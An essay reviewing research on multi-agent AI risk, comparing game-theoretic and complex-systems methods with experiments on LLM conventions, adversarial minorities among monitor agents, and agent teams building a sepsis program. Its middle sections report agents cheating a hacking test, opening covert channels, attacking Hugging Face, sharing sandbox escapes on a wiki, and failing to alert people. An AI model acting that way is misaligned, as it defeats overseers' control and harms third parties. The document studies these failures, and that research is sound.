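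To predict which word a group will settle on, one has to know how its agents respond to what they remember. Suppose an agent with no memories picks two words equally often, but an agent that remembers both words equally often picks the first 55% of the time. Testing a single agent without memories would reveal no bias. In a large group, the first word gradually becomes more common in the agents' memories, which makes them even more likely to pick it. In a small group, a few chance matches can decide the outcome before this bias has much effect. Flint and colleagues found a similar shift from chance to a steady bias as groups grew.

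For very large groups, they replaced the simulation with an equation:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents whose memory is in state k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i ends up with memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term counts agents leaving state k, and the sum counts those arriving. Solving the equation shows which starting points lead to which word.

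The group's bias is therefore hard to predict from an agent's first choice, but it follows from how that agent would respond to every possible history, so the bias is at most weakly emergent. In very large groups it may not be even weakly emergent, because the equation replaces a step-by-step simulation of the agents.

### Can game theory predict the winning word?

The naming game is a coordination game, and game theorists have a theory of which convention should win in such games. H. Peyton Young published it in 1993, as did Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob in separate work. They assume that players usually choose the best reply to what others have been doing but occasionally make mistakes. Enough mistakes at once can move a population from one convention to another. A convention is stochastically stable if the population still follows it for a substantial share of the time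 as mistakes become extremely rare.

Suppose 24 agents each earn 2 for matching on A, 1 for matching on B and nothing for failing to match. An agent using B gains by switching if more than a third of the others use A, but an agent using A gains by switching only if more than two-thirds of the others use B. So it takes about 8 simultaneous mistakes to move the population from B to A, and about 16 to move it from A to B. If each agent errs 1% of the time, the mistakes needed to leave A are about 10¹⁶ times less likely than those needed to leave B, so the theory predicts A wherever the population starts.

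In the experiments by Flint and colleagues, however, both words had the same payoff. Leaving either convention took the same number of mistakes, so the theory in this form predicts that each word will become the convention half the time.

A game theorist can reproduce the bias by making mistakes more likely after some histories than others. But James Bergin and Barton Lipman showed in 1996 that suitable mistake rates can make any stable convention the predicted one, so a forecast requires measuring these rates in the agents. Schelling's focal points don't explain the bias either, because a word that stood out should have attracted agents on their first choice. The group agrees because its members have an incentive to match, but the convention it settles on comes from the models' response patterns.

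These experiments provide little evidence about the size of any harm, because every group contained copies of one model and the researchers chose word pairs known to provoke bias.

### How large a minority can tip a group?

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) gave agents a choice with clearer safety consequences. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B acted as security monitors. They were paired at random, and each decided whether to escalate an alert to a person or dismiss it. Under the rules in the prompt, an agent gained 100 points for matching its partner's choice and lost 50 for differing. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with adversaries that always dismissed the alert.

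If a share q of an agent's partners dismiss, dismissing earns 150q − 50 points on average and escalating earns 100 − 150q. Dismissing is therefore better when q exceeds one half. By this reasoning, a minority could never overturn a convention that everyone else followed.

Researchers have found much lower thresholds. Damon Centola and colleagues reported in 2018 that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention among people. In 2011 Jierui Xie and colleagues calculated a threshold of about 10% in a simple naming-game model.

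A game theorist can explain thresholds below one half if agents see only a sample of the population. Suppose each agent in a large population follows the majority of the five choices it remembers. If 16% of agents are committed to a new convention, it stalls at about 23% of all choices. At 17%, enough of the others see three or more examples by chance and switch. Their choices then give others more examples, until the whole population has switched.

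The language models behaved differently. With five adversaries in the group, an honest agent's partners dismissed the alert about 83% of the time. An agent that followed the majority of five remembered partner choices would then have dismissed it about 96% of the time, but the honest agents did so only 68% of the time. They dismissed it 61% of the time with two adversaries and 66% with four, with no tipping point between two and four.

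The reason is that the agents responded gradually. An agent that simply follows the majority switches from never dismissing to always dismissing when the number of dismissals it remembers rises from two to three. In the experiment, one more remembered dismissal raised the average probability of dismissing by at most 18 percentage points. With responses this gradual, the fitted model has one stable state, and the adversaries only shift it. When honest agents replaced six adversaries after 5 or 30 rounds, average behaviour returned close to its original level. The estimate is uncertain enough that a second stable state remains possible, and Magistrali and Shani leave open how large a minority would have to be to tip a group.

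The researchers could predict the size of the shift before the attack. They measured how agents responded to each number of remembered dismissals while all the agents were honest, then calculated the rate of dismissal that would sustain itself once the adversaries joined. For two, four and five adversaries, the forecasts were off by less than one percentage point. A constant guess of 65% would also have met their standard for success, which allowed an error of 5 points, but its average error would have been five times as large. Forecasts for groups of up to 48 agents met the same standard, though they tended to be too high.

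Tests of single agents were a poorer guide to how groups behaved. On its own, the model was about 4 percentage points more likely to dismiss one borderline alert than another, and even this gap depended on which answer the prompt listed first. In groups, it was 28 percentage points more likely to dismiss the other alert, although the reward for matching was the same for both.

A game theorist can replace strict best replies with noisy ones, in which agents choose the better option more often but not always. This would produce gradual responses, but it requires a separate estimate of how the agents lean on each alert. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether agents conform spontaneously, because the prompt told them to match. It shows, however, that the reward for matching was not enough to predict how strongly they would conform.

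Changing what agents could see also changed the outcome. For one alert, three adversaries who argued their case raised dismissals by 21 points when honest agents' reasons were hidden, and lowered them by 2 when the reasons were visible. For the other alert, visible reasons reduced the effect of an attack but raised dismissals even without one, which a safety team that measured only resistance to attack would have missed. Groups that saw reasons reached sustained dismissal by at least three-quarters of honest agents an average of 39 rounds earlier than groups that saw random words instead.

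### A team in which nobody checks

Conventions involve agents that want to match. Teams can also fail when all the agents work on the same project and each does its assigned part. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and reported that the teams were more effective but less aligned (*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*). Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why this happens in *Aligning AI Teams*.

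In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The 100 test patients included 28 cases, so meeting the first goal meant catching at least 27, which would cost at least $1,445 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss.

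A single agent did the whole job in one arrangement, while in the other a manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

In a second task, agents built a news recommender from a set of articles, the most popular of which were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. No one could have forecast a team's result from a single agent's performance, or even from how the same model's team did on another task.

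In both tasks, a safer program almost automatically does worse on the business goal. The teams' better business results therefore aren't evidence of a new group capability, because the teams may have given more weight to the business goal and less to safety.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and so to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. When the researchers controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell by 84%, to 4 points.

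That figure probably shouldn't be read as the exact share caused by diffusion of responsibility, because a language model labelled the agents' behaviour after being given each run's outcome, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theorists have a model of this problem, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group gains b if at least one member acts, but anyone who acts pays a cost c, which is smaller than b. Someone alone would always act. In a group of n, there is an equilibrium in which each member acts with probability

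p = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)).

Suppose checking lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and preventing the failure raises every agent's payoff by 10. With eight agents, each checks 28% of the time, and 7% of the time nobody checks. Adding agents makes each one less likely to check and raises the chance that nobody does towards 10%.

There are also equilibria in which one particular member always acts and the others never do. A manager can solve the problem by naming that member, and a similar remedy worked. Appointing a safety lead with authority to change any part of the program raised the sepsis score by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team. A written safety specification raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, which also makes sense if each could still leave the job to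 someone else.

Other results fit the dilemma less well. Running the finished program on some data takes very little effort compared with the harm of missing a fatal illness, so c/b is small, and in this equilibrium the chance that nobody acts never exceeds c/b. Agents with the same objective should also have been able to agree in a group chat on who would check. The chat helped Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview somewhat on the sepsis task, but it was unreliable overall. The dilemma also gives no reason for an agent to explain away a harm it has found.

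The division of labour may matter more than agents' calculations about what others will do. The manager gave each coder one module, and an agent that follows instructions closely may not see checking the whole program as part of its task. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is often sensible, because agents that take on unassigned work can also be dangerous. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving equally narrow tasks to teams of different sizes. The volunteer's dilemma implies that each agent will check less often in a larger team, whereas narrow instructions alone would have the same effect at any size.

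A mechanism designer could fairly call the narrow task a badly written contract, but every model received the same kind of contract for the sepsis task, and the loss ranged from 1 point to 59.

### Agents that found each other

In these experiments, researchers decided which agents could talk to each other. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (*Xeno-Interpretability*, 2026) cite two incidents from 2026 in which agents established communication that nobody had planned.

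The better documented one occurred at OpenAI in July. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days there and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI released its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated. The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into by the intended route. While looking for ways to cheat, some agents discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mostly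 hoping to learn how the test was scored.

The agents soon developed conventions for replies, file sharing and vetoes. One created a personal mailbox that nobody used. Another invented the same thing hours later, and others copied it. Coordination games explain such conventions well, since a mailbox becomes useful once other agents know to use it.

The board also provides the best evidence that a group can have capabilities its members lack. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One is easily explained, because a single agent, however capable, could not learn how its own answer was scored. Each agent shut down as soon as it submitted its answer, but it could arrange for information about the scoring to reach agents that were still running.

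Cooperative game theory can represent a group that achieves more than the sum of what its members could achieve separately, because it assigns a value to each possible coalition. But the analyst has to supply those values, and testing agents in isolation cannot provide them.

A group can also make mistakes that its members don't correct. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers they needed, but they believed that a grader would read their records and reject answers obtained the wrong way. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting what they had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days trying to get around the imagined grader.

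The other incident involved a German public wiki. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages there under 3,700 names over six weeks. They shared test answers and ways around restrictions. The researchers who found the messages released the underlying data with their report, and the software developer Simon Willison converted it into a searchable database. Ars Technica said the agents were probably taking a test of hacking ability, whereas Willison described their task as a web research benchmark.

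According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), volunteers have since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but much of it lacks independent confirmation, and OpenAI has acknowledged only the German wiki. The wiki shows that agents can pool information without a plan, but it is weaker evidence of a new group capability than the message board, where investigators could compare the messages with about 1,300 records of the agents' reasoning and actions.

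### Why did agents help each other?

Wijk and colleagues found little sign of free riding among agents using the message board, although incentives should have made the board vulnerable to it, as in a large public goods game. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing the test.

Self-interest explains some of these sacrifices. Many volunteers had nearly used up their computing budgets or believed they had already disqualified themselves, so they had little to lose. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed to an experiment after reasoning that its prospects were close to zero anyway. Another had proposed a risky experiment and encouraged others to try it, but cancelled its own attempt because the danger to its task outweighed the likely benefit.

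But agents also shared discoveries when they expected nothing in return, and described this as helping their peers. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one research model. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain the behaviour.

Gal Kaminka's *Swarms can be rational* (2025) shows how incentives could explain cooperation in swarms. Swarm members sometimes act for the group even when this leaves them worse off, and without knowing how their actions affect it. Kaminka shows that, in some settings, designers can turn the group's benefit into a reward that each member measures locally. For example, when robots get in each other's way, the reward can depend on how quickly they resolve the encounter, how much working time they gain and an estimate of their effect on others. Each robot learns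 to maximise its own reward, and in equilibrium this also maximises the group's benefit.

In the pot game with ten agents, for example, contributing 1 leaves an agent 0.7 worse off but raises the group's total by 2. An agent rewarded in training for the change in that total would contribute even without a fine or a second round. Its behaviour would look selfless to someone who knew only its share of the pot.

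Kaminka's result undermines the argument that incentives cannot explain cooperation that leaves a member of the group worse off. It does not establish that the OpenAI agents had learned a reward of this kind. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, and the agents' task instructions did not include helping each other.

The agents' restraint was less impressive than their generosity. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and a few refused to take particular steps. In their search, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone. One agent reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials, much like the coders who left a faulty program to somebody else.

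### Whether a group can have its own goal

The experiments are good evidence that groups can be hard to predict from members tested alone, and the message board supports the claim about new capabilities. Showing that a group has a goal of its own requires stronger evidence. By Dennett's test, ascribing a goal to the group must help predict its behaviour. For the goal to be new, ascribing it must also give better predictions than the members' own goals and the rules by which they interact.

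A group can reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose three agents agree to release a program only if it is both fast and safe. One thinks it is both, one thinks it is only fast, and one thinks it is only safe. If they vote on each question separately, majorities find the program fast and safe, so the group releases it even though two of the three would not have. Christian List and Philip Pettit have used voting puzzles like this one to argue that groups can be agents. But an analyst who knew the voting rule and the members' opinions could predict the release without ascribing a goal to the group.

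The agents on the message board can look like a single agent trying to fool a scorer. This description correctly predicts that some agents would risk their own tasks and that agents about to stop would hand their research to successors. One successor assigned work to many other agents, including projects that continued after the agents that started them had shut down.

However, the members mostly had that goal already. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour found that 97 were interested in information about the scorer, while 21 mentioned helping peers or strengthening the group. Wijk and colleagues had not checked those labels closely, and they warn that the AI agents they used for the analysis may have exaggerated how coordinated the activity was. On July 12 many participants, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running, and the attack wound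 down. A group that reliably pursued a goal of its own might have replaced those agents.

The goal of fooling the scorer therefore predicts much of what happened, but an analyst can attribute that goal to the individual agents, along with a willingness to help one another. Neither incident is a clear case of a group pursuing something its members did not.

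## Which framing gives more tractable research

Research is tractable if a small team can get an answer, other people can check it, and a designer can use it to decide what to do. Game theory meets the first two conditions once somebody has written down the game, but nobody has done this for most deployments of AI agents. The simulations used in complex-systems research don't need a list of payoffs, but their results are harder to check. Both framings have produced remedies that worked in experiments, but few have a track record outside the laboratory.

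### Short models and their limits

In the pot game, a line of algebra shows that a fine above 0.7 makes all ten agents contribute, and anyone can check it by hand. Proofs also save work by showing what can't be done, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does for market designers.

Theorists achieve this clarity by leaving things out. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) write in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* that researchers have formally specified only artificial games, like card games, and highly simplified versions of real situations. They credit simplified models with deep insights into markets and conflicts, but researchers then have to judge whether the missing complications matter. The omissions may also be systematic, because theorists tend to drop whatever makes a model hard to solve. Complicated dynamics and differences between agents, which interest complex-systems researchers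 most, are easier to include in a simulation.

### Why equilibria are hard to compute

Just writing down a game can take a lot of work. Fifty drivers choosing between two roads can produce about 1.1 quadrillion combinations of choices. The game is manageable only because travel times depend on how many drivers take each road, not on which drivers they are, so there are only 51 cases to consider.

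Even with a complete table of payoffs, finding an equilibrium may be infeasible. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has an equilibrium, but his proof gives no efficient way to find one. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for three players, meaning it is among the hardest in the class PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two players.

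Solving a problem in PPAD is like finding the end of a path, given its start, on a huge but finite map of one-way paths that never branch or merge. The path must end somewhere, but it may pass through more points than any computer could visit, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. According to *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011), finding market prices that balance supply and demand and dividing a cake without envy are problems of the same kind. An efficient method for finding Nash equilibria in every game would also give one for every other problem in PPAD.

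The difficulty of computing an equilibrium also matters for prediction. Daskalakis and colleagues write that "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market". AI agents are computer programs, so the argument applies to them directly. Biggar and colleagues extend it to learning, conjecturing that no practical learning rule reaches equilibrium in every game.

Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because linear programming solves them efficiently. But *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves that when two teams of two play against each other, finding even a close approximation to an equilibrium is PPAD-complete.

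Even approximate Nash equilibria can be hard to find. *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014) proves that, for some fixed margin of error, the problem stays PPAD-complete even if each player has only two actions and interacts with at most three others. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what efficient methods can guarantee when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For two players, these methods find strategies from which neither player could gain more than about 0.31 by switching. For three players, the bound is 0.5. Extending the three-player method one player at a time gives bounds of 0.67 for four players and 0.89 for ten. The ten-player bound is almost worthless because no player could ever gain more than 1.

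Deng and colleagues prove that this decline is unavoidable if the hardest PPAD problems take as long to solve as many theorists assume. Under that assumption, no efficient method can keep the possible gain below any fixed level short of 1 for every number of players. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein had shown that the problem remains hard even if a few players are allowed to be far from their best response, provided that a conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD is true. In a 2026 preprint, OpenAI reported a proof of that conjecture.

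These hardness results, like those on learning rules, concern the worst case. Daskalakis and colleagues note that the Lemke-Howson algorithm for two-player games appears to work quickly in practice. A designer can also sometimes choose rules that make an equilibrium easier to find. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) cites a proof that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in a model of second-price auctions. But a first-price model in which bidders stay within budget by sitting out some auctions has only one equilibrium, which a computer can approximate efficiently. The hardness results therefore matter more for large groups of agents than for small games.

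### Unknown payoffs and imperfect reasoners

A more common obstacle is that the analyst doesn't know the payoffs. When two companies' purchasing agents negotiate, each agent's goals depend on its training, its prompt and its owner's contracts, much of which is secret. Empirical game-theoretic analysis, the hybrid method that estimates payoffs by simulation, can help if the analyst has access to the agents. Wellman and colleagues describe a 2003 tournament in which research teams entered programs to trade in a simulated supply chain, and the programs had bouts of ruinous price cutting. An empirical game built from the entrants' purchasing strategies helped explain why, but only after the tournament.

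Knowing the payoffs is still not enough if the agents do not act on them. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests language models on a collective-risk dilemma, a game researchers devised to study climate policy. Players contribute towards a shared target, and if the group misses it, they may lose whatever they kept. Suppose six players have 40 units each, the target is 120, and five players have given 20. The sixth can give 20 and keep 20 for certain, or give nothing and risk losing all 40. A player who wants the highest expected payoff should give if the risk of loss is above one half. At zero risk, giving anything only lowers the player's payoff.

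Language models nevertheless contributed when the risk was zero. Most of these contributions shrank when the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then gave little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. Misunderstanding the game does not fully explain the other models' behavior, because in separate questions several models ranked the two choices correctly and changed the ranking as the risk changed, yet kept contributing the same amount. An analyst who predicted their contributions from the exact payoffs would have been wrong.

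### Simulations that can fit anything

A modeller who doesn't specify payoffs has to specify rules of behaviour instead. Wellman and colleagues call agent-based modelling "too flexible" on its own, because a modeller can produce almost any outcome by choosing suitable rules. The "garbage-in-garbage-out" criticism that Barfuss and colleagues report arises for the same reason.

The two-road example shows why a good fit is weak evidence. In the learning model with a rate of 0.1, the share of traffic on one road swings daily between about 98% and 2%. A second model, in which every driver has a 98% chance of taking whichever road was faster yesterday, produces the same swings and the same average trip of 97 minutes. Suppose the city widens both roads, so that full congestion adds 20 minutes to a trip instead of 80. In the learning model, the swings die out within days because drivers react to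 the size of the difference in travel time. They continue in the second model, where drivers react only to which road was faster. Observations of the original traffic could not show which forecast is right, because both models fit them equally well.

*The Future of Agent-Based Modeling*, a blog post by the creator of the popular simulation tool AgentMaps, makes this point about models of people. After advising hundreds of users, the creator concluded that such models were mostly useless for the large social problems that had inspired the tool. The exceptions were fields such as transport and supply chains, where people have few options. This is one practitioner's opinion, but it is mildly encouraging for research on AI agents, since participants in an auction or a queue for testing code also have few options.

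Researchers can use language models to simulate people instead of writing rules for their behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a systematic review, found that researchers had not adequately validated these simulations against reality. It argues that language models may make this problem worse, because their behaviour is hard to interpret and replicate. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), most studies that measured variety in behaviour found less among simulated people than among real people.

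Results can also depend on details that researchers consider trivial. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play ten rounds of the Prisoners' Dilemma. They told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, and varied whether this was written as prose, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2's rate of cooperation differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats, while another model's differed by only 1 point. Ye and colleagues call for modest robustness checks when exploring an idea, stronger ones when explaining a mechanism and the strongest when recommending a policy.

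Such checks take a lot of computation. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) cites an epidemic simulation in which 1,000 language-model agents could take more than 90 hours to run on one machine. A researcher who tried three versions of each of six design choices, in every combination, with 30 runs per combination, would need 21,870 runs. If each run had 50 agents acting for 100 rounds, the model would have to make about 109 million decisions. Changing one choice at a time would take only 390 runs, but the researcher would miss any effect that depends on a combination. Letting one representative agent decide for many similar ones, as the traffic study does, also saves computation but hides differences between them.

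### When the simulated agents are the real ones

Much of this criticism concerns language models standing in for people. In research on AI risk, the agent in the simulation can be the same model that companies deploy, so researchers don't need to compare its behaviour with people's. They can also copy it, erase its memory and run it again.

Ezaki and colleagues made good use of this in their server experiment. To find out why private numbers helped, they gave 24 numbers to 216 GPT-6.1 Sol agents in groups of nine. The members of each group all had the same number in one arrangement and different numbers in the other. The full set of prompts was the same in both, and only the grouping changed. The agents sent 160 requests to the larger server in one arrangement and 158 in the other, but the groups with different numbers completed all eight possible jobs in 9 of 24 cases, and the groups with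 a shared number never did. The improvement therefore came from how the choices were spread across groups. If the experimenters had regrouped 216 people instead, those people would have remembered the first trial.

Copying also helps game theorists, who can rerun a round with one agent's action changed and everything else fixed to measure what the agent would have gained by deviating. Researchers can measure how a model responds to each situation before simulating a group. Magistrali and Shani used such measurements to forecast the effect of adversaries to within a percentage point.

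But the answer may apply only to one model and one prompt. Claude Haiku chose the larger server in every condition of the same experiment, so the private numbers did not change its choice. Using the deployed model also does not remove the sensitivity to formatting that Ye and colleagues found, because language models themselves have it. Researchers still have to guess how users, competitors and other companies' agents will behave, and they have to repeat the work when a developer releases a new version.

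### Agentic Microphysics

In *Agentic Microphysics* (April 2026), Pierucci and colleagues propose a general method for such experiments. They argue that taxonomies list the risks of groups and observation shows some of them occurring, but neither identifies which conditions are enough to cause them. They call the method "generative safety", after a tradition in social science which holds that nobody has explained a pattern until they have produced it in a simulation.

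The method has five stages. Researchers choose a risk, such as collusion, and write down local rules that might produce it. They build a group of agents that follow these rules and see whether the risk appears, then vary the conditions to find thresholds. Next, they test remedies in the same environment. Finally, they compare the results with data from deployed systems. Pierucci and colleagues also require an explanation to both reproduce a pattern and identify the process behind it. This is sensible, since both models of the swinging traffic would reproduce the pattern.

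They illustrate the method with an experiment on herding, in which agents converge on the same choices because of what others have chosen. Agents with no memory of earlier visits chose which items to endorse in a 48-item news feed modelled on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The items appeared in a new random order on each visit. The experimenters either hid the number of likes, showed the likes that earlier agents had given, or planted likes of their own.

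An item's position in the feed affected the agents' choices far more than its number of likes. The agents chose almost entirely from the first few items and almost never chose items far down the feed, even those with many likes. Among the first few, they chose items with some likes more often than items with none, but additional likes made no consistent difference. Pierucci and colleagues warn that an attacker who controlled the ranking could direct the attention of many agents at once.

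The experiment is small enough for other teams to repeat, and it identifies a specific thing to change. Its connection to herding is weaker. If agents look only at the top three of 48 items in random order, each item is in the top three on one visit in sixteen, and attention spreads evenly over the feed. Attention concentrates on a few items only if the platform shows everyone the same items first. The experiment therefore identifies one ingredient of herding, and most of that ingredient has little to do with other agents' choices. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that designers could use the finding, but they report no test of a remedy for the feed and no comparison with a live platform, so the example does not reach their fourth and fifth stages.

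### Remedies and their record

The two framings tend to suggest different remedies, though researchers from either could use all of them.

| Remedy | Usual source | Where tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Incentive analysis | Simulated markets with language models | Enforced rules reduced collusion where a ban in the prompt could fail |
| Information design | Incentive analysis | Server experiment | Private numbers helped two models and did nothing for a third |
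| Commitment devices | Incentive analysis | Mainly proofs | Cooperation becomes an equilibrium if agents can verify each other's commitments |
| Trading halts | Dynamical analysis | US futures market, 2010 | Futures prices steadied, but many shares kept falling |
| Staggered updates | Dynamical analysis | Proposal for AI agents | No trial to judge by |
| Limits on adaptation | Dynamical analysis | Simulated users choosing agents | Slower copying helped large groups in the pot game and hurt small groups sharing a resource |
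| Early-warning indicators | Dynamical analysis | Learning equations | Learning slowed near a threshold, but nobody used this as an alarm |

The server experiment is the best-controlled entry in the table. Private numbers raised Gemini's average by 2.21 completed jobs out of a possible eight, a larger gain than GPT-6.1 Sol's. The trading halt is the only remedy here with evidence from a real market, but that evidence is a single event with no comparison, and prices might have steadied anyway.

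Staggered updates are easy to test on paper. In the two-road model, if 70% of drivers start on one road and the learning rate is 0.1, traffic swings between the roads forever when everyone adjusts daily. If a quarter of the drivers adjust each day, in rotation, the first road's share falls to 55% the next day and 50% the day after, and stays there, even though nobody's incentives or learning rate has changed. However, the calculation assumes that drivers follow a simple rule, and Ezaki and colleagues found that simple simulated drivers poorly predicted how language models behaved on the same roads.

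Each kind of remedy requires different knowledge. A designer setting a fine has to be able to observe the harmful action and know what agents gain from it. A halt requires neither, but somebody has to choose its trigger threshold, and a low threshold will interrupt harmless fluctuations. Barfuss and colleagues suggest borrowing early-warning indicators from complex-systems science to detect nearby critical transitions during learning. An operator using slow learning as a signal would have to know how quickly the group normally settles. The signal would also give no warning of a sudden shock, such as the simultaneous failure of agents that share a flaw.

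### One problem, several methods

In 2023, a commenter on a dialogue about complex systems on the forum LessWrong proposed a more direct way to compare methods. Researchers would model one problem in several ways within the same computing environment and compare the answers, ideally after agreeing on what counts as a better answer. The commenter expected this to require much software engineering. Another commenter wanted to see it done for questions about AI risk.

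Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) made a partial attempt at this comparison in *Media and responsible AI governance*. Their game has four roles: AI developers, regulators, users, and media commentators who can pay to investigate whether a product is safe. They analysed the same payoffs with the replicator equation, with a model of finite populations whose members copy each other's strategies, and with GPT-4o and Mistral Large agents playing the roles.

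The equations yield simple conditions. Suppose investigating lowers a commentator's payoff by 0.5, a correct recommendation raises it by 1, a wrong one lowers it by 1, and a commentator who does not investigate is wrong half the time. Investigating then increases the commentator's payoff only if more than half of users follow the commentators' advice. Balabanova and colleagues report that the game-theoretic analysis and the language-model simulations both revealed conditions under which effective regulation and safe development emerge. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which makes a similar comparison without the media, reports larger differences between the two methods. Its language-model agents were less trusting and more inclined to defect than the game-theoretic agents, and the results depended on which language model was used.

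Neither study shows which method is better. The methods disagreed about developers and regulators, but neither study had an independent outcome to check the answers against. In Balabanova's study, the language models also played a single round without communicating, so the experiment could not test whether the equations predict how a group's behavior changes over time.

Forecasts of how AI agents will behave can be checked against what the agents actually do. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* therefore comes closer to a comparison of methods. It applies several tests to the same game, including exact best responses and selection in mixed populations, although its purpose is to find out whether models respond to incentives, not which method forecasts best. The road experiment also had most of what such a comparison needs: payoffs simple enough for equilibrium analysis, a simulation with simple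 drivers, real language models and an outcome measured in minutes. Neither the equilibrium analysis nor the simulation predicted the lock-in, but the simulated drivers followed a standard rule that nobody had fitted to language models.

A full comparison would give a game theorist and a complex-systems modeller the same agents and the same amount of compute, and ask each for a forecast before the main run. In the two-road example, judges could score each forecast by its error in minutes, then try each side's remedy and measure the minutes saved. The comparison would need several environments, because a single auction with known values favours equilibrium analysis, while a road with daily feedback favours a dynamical model.

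## Why alignment researchers have favoured equilibrium analysis

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, chose their methods long before anyone could have run a comparison between equilibrium analysis and complex-systems methods. Most of them used neither, because they studied a single AI system and the person it was supposed to serve. The common account that they preferred equilibrium analysis is more plausible for the minority who worked on several AIs at once.

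### How strong was the preference?

Much early alignment research grew out of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which overlap on the forum LessWrong. In *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective world-modeling* (2021), Andrew Critch argues that these communities had become biased towards ignoring situations in which many AIs serve many people. He had found it harder to interest LessWrong's readers in the subject than to interest conscientious AI researchers elsewhere.

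In a reply, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center guessed that fewer than 2% of papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, were about several AIs, compared with 10% to 20% for the two communities. These are one participant's impressions, but Critch accepted the comparison. He was complaining that the communities lagged behind the people most skilled at gaining and using power, rather than behind the average AI researcher.

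Christiano's examples of multi-AI work are more informative about methods than his percentages are. They include game theory among AIs, bargaining solutions, protocols for reaching agreements and designs that let an AI give assurances to other organisations. He doesn't mention cascades, learning dynamics or selection, but this is only weak evidence because he was writing a quick comment and ended the list with "etc."

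Three research agendas from 2020 show that game theory was clearly the leading framing in a small field, though not the only one. Jesse Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk concentrates on commitment, threats and bargaining. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, groups its problems under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and draws heavily on game theory. Critch and David Krueger sort problems by how many people and how many AIs are involved, which fits either a game-theoretic or a complex-systems framing.

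### Silence, simplicity and inheritance

Some of the usual explanations account only for the shortage of multi-agent research. Critch describes a period when influential rationalists deliberately avoided discussing competition over AI because they feared provoking companies and governments into fighting over whose values it would serve. Critch sometimes did the same. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on having to defend a fragile sense of common purpose whenever somebody asked "Friendly to who?".

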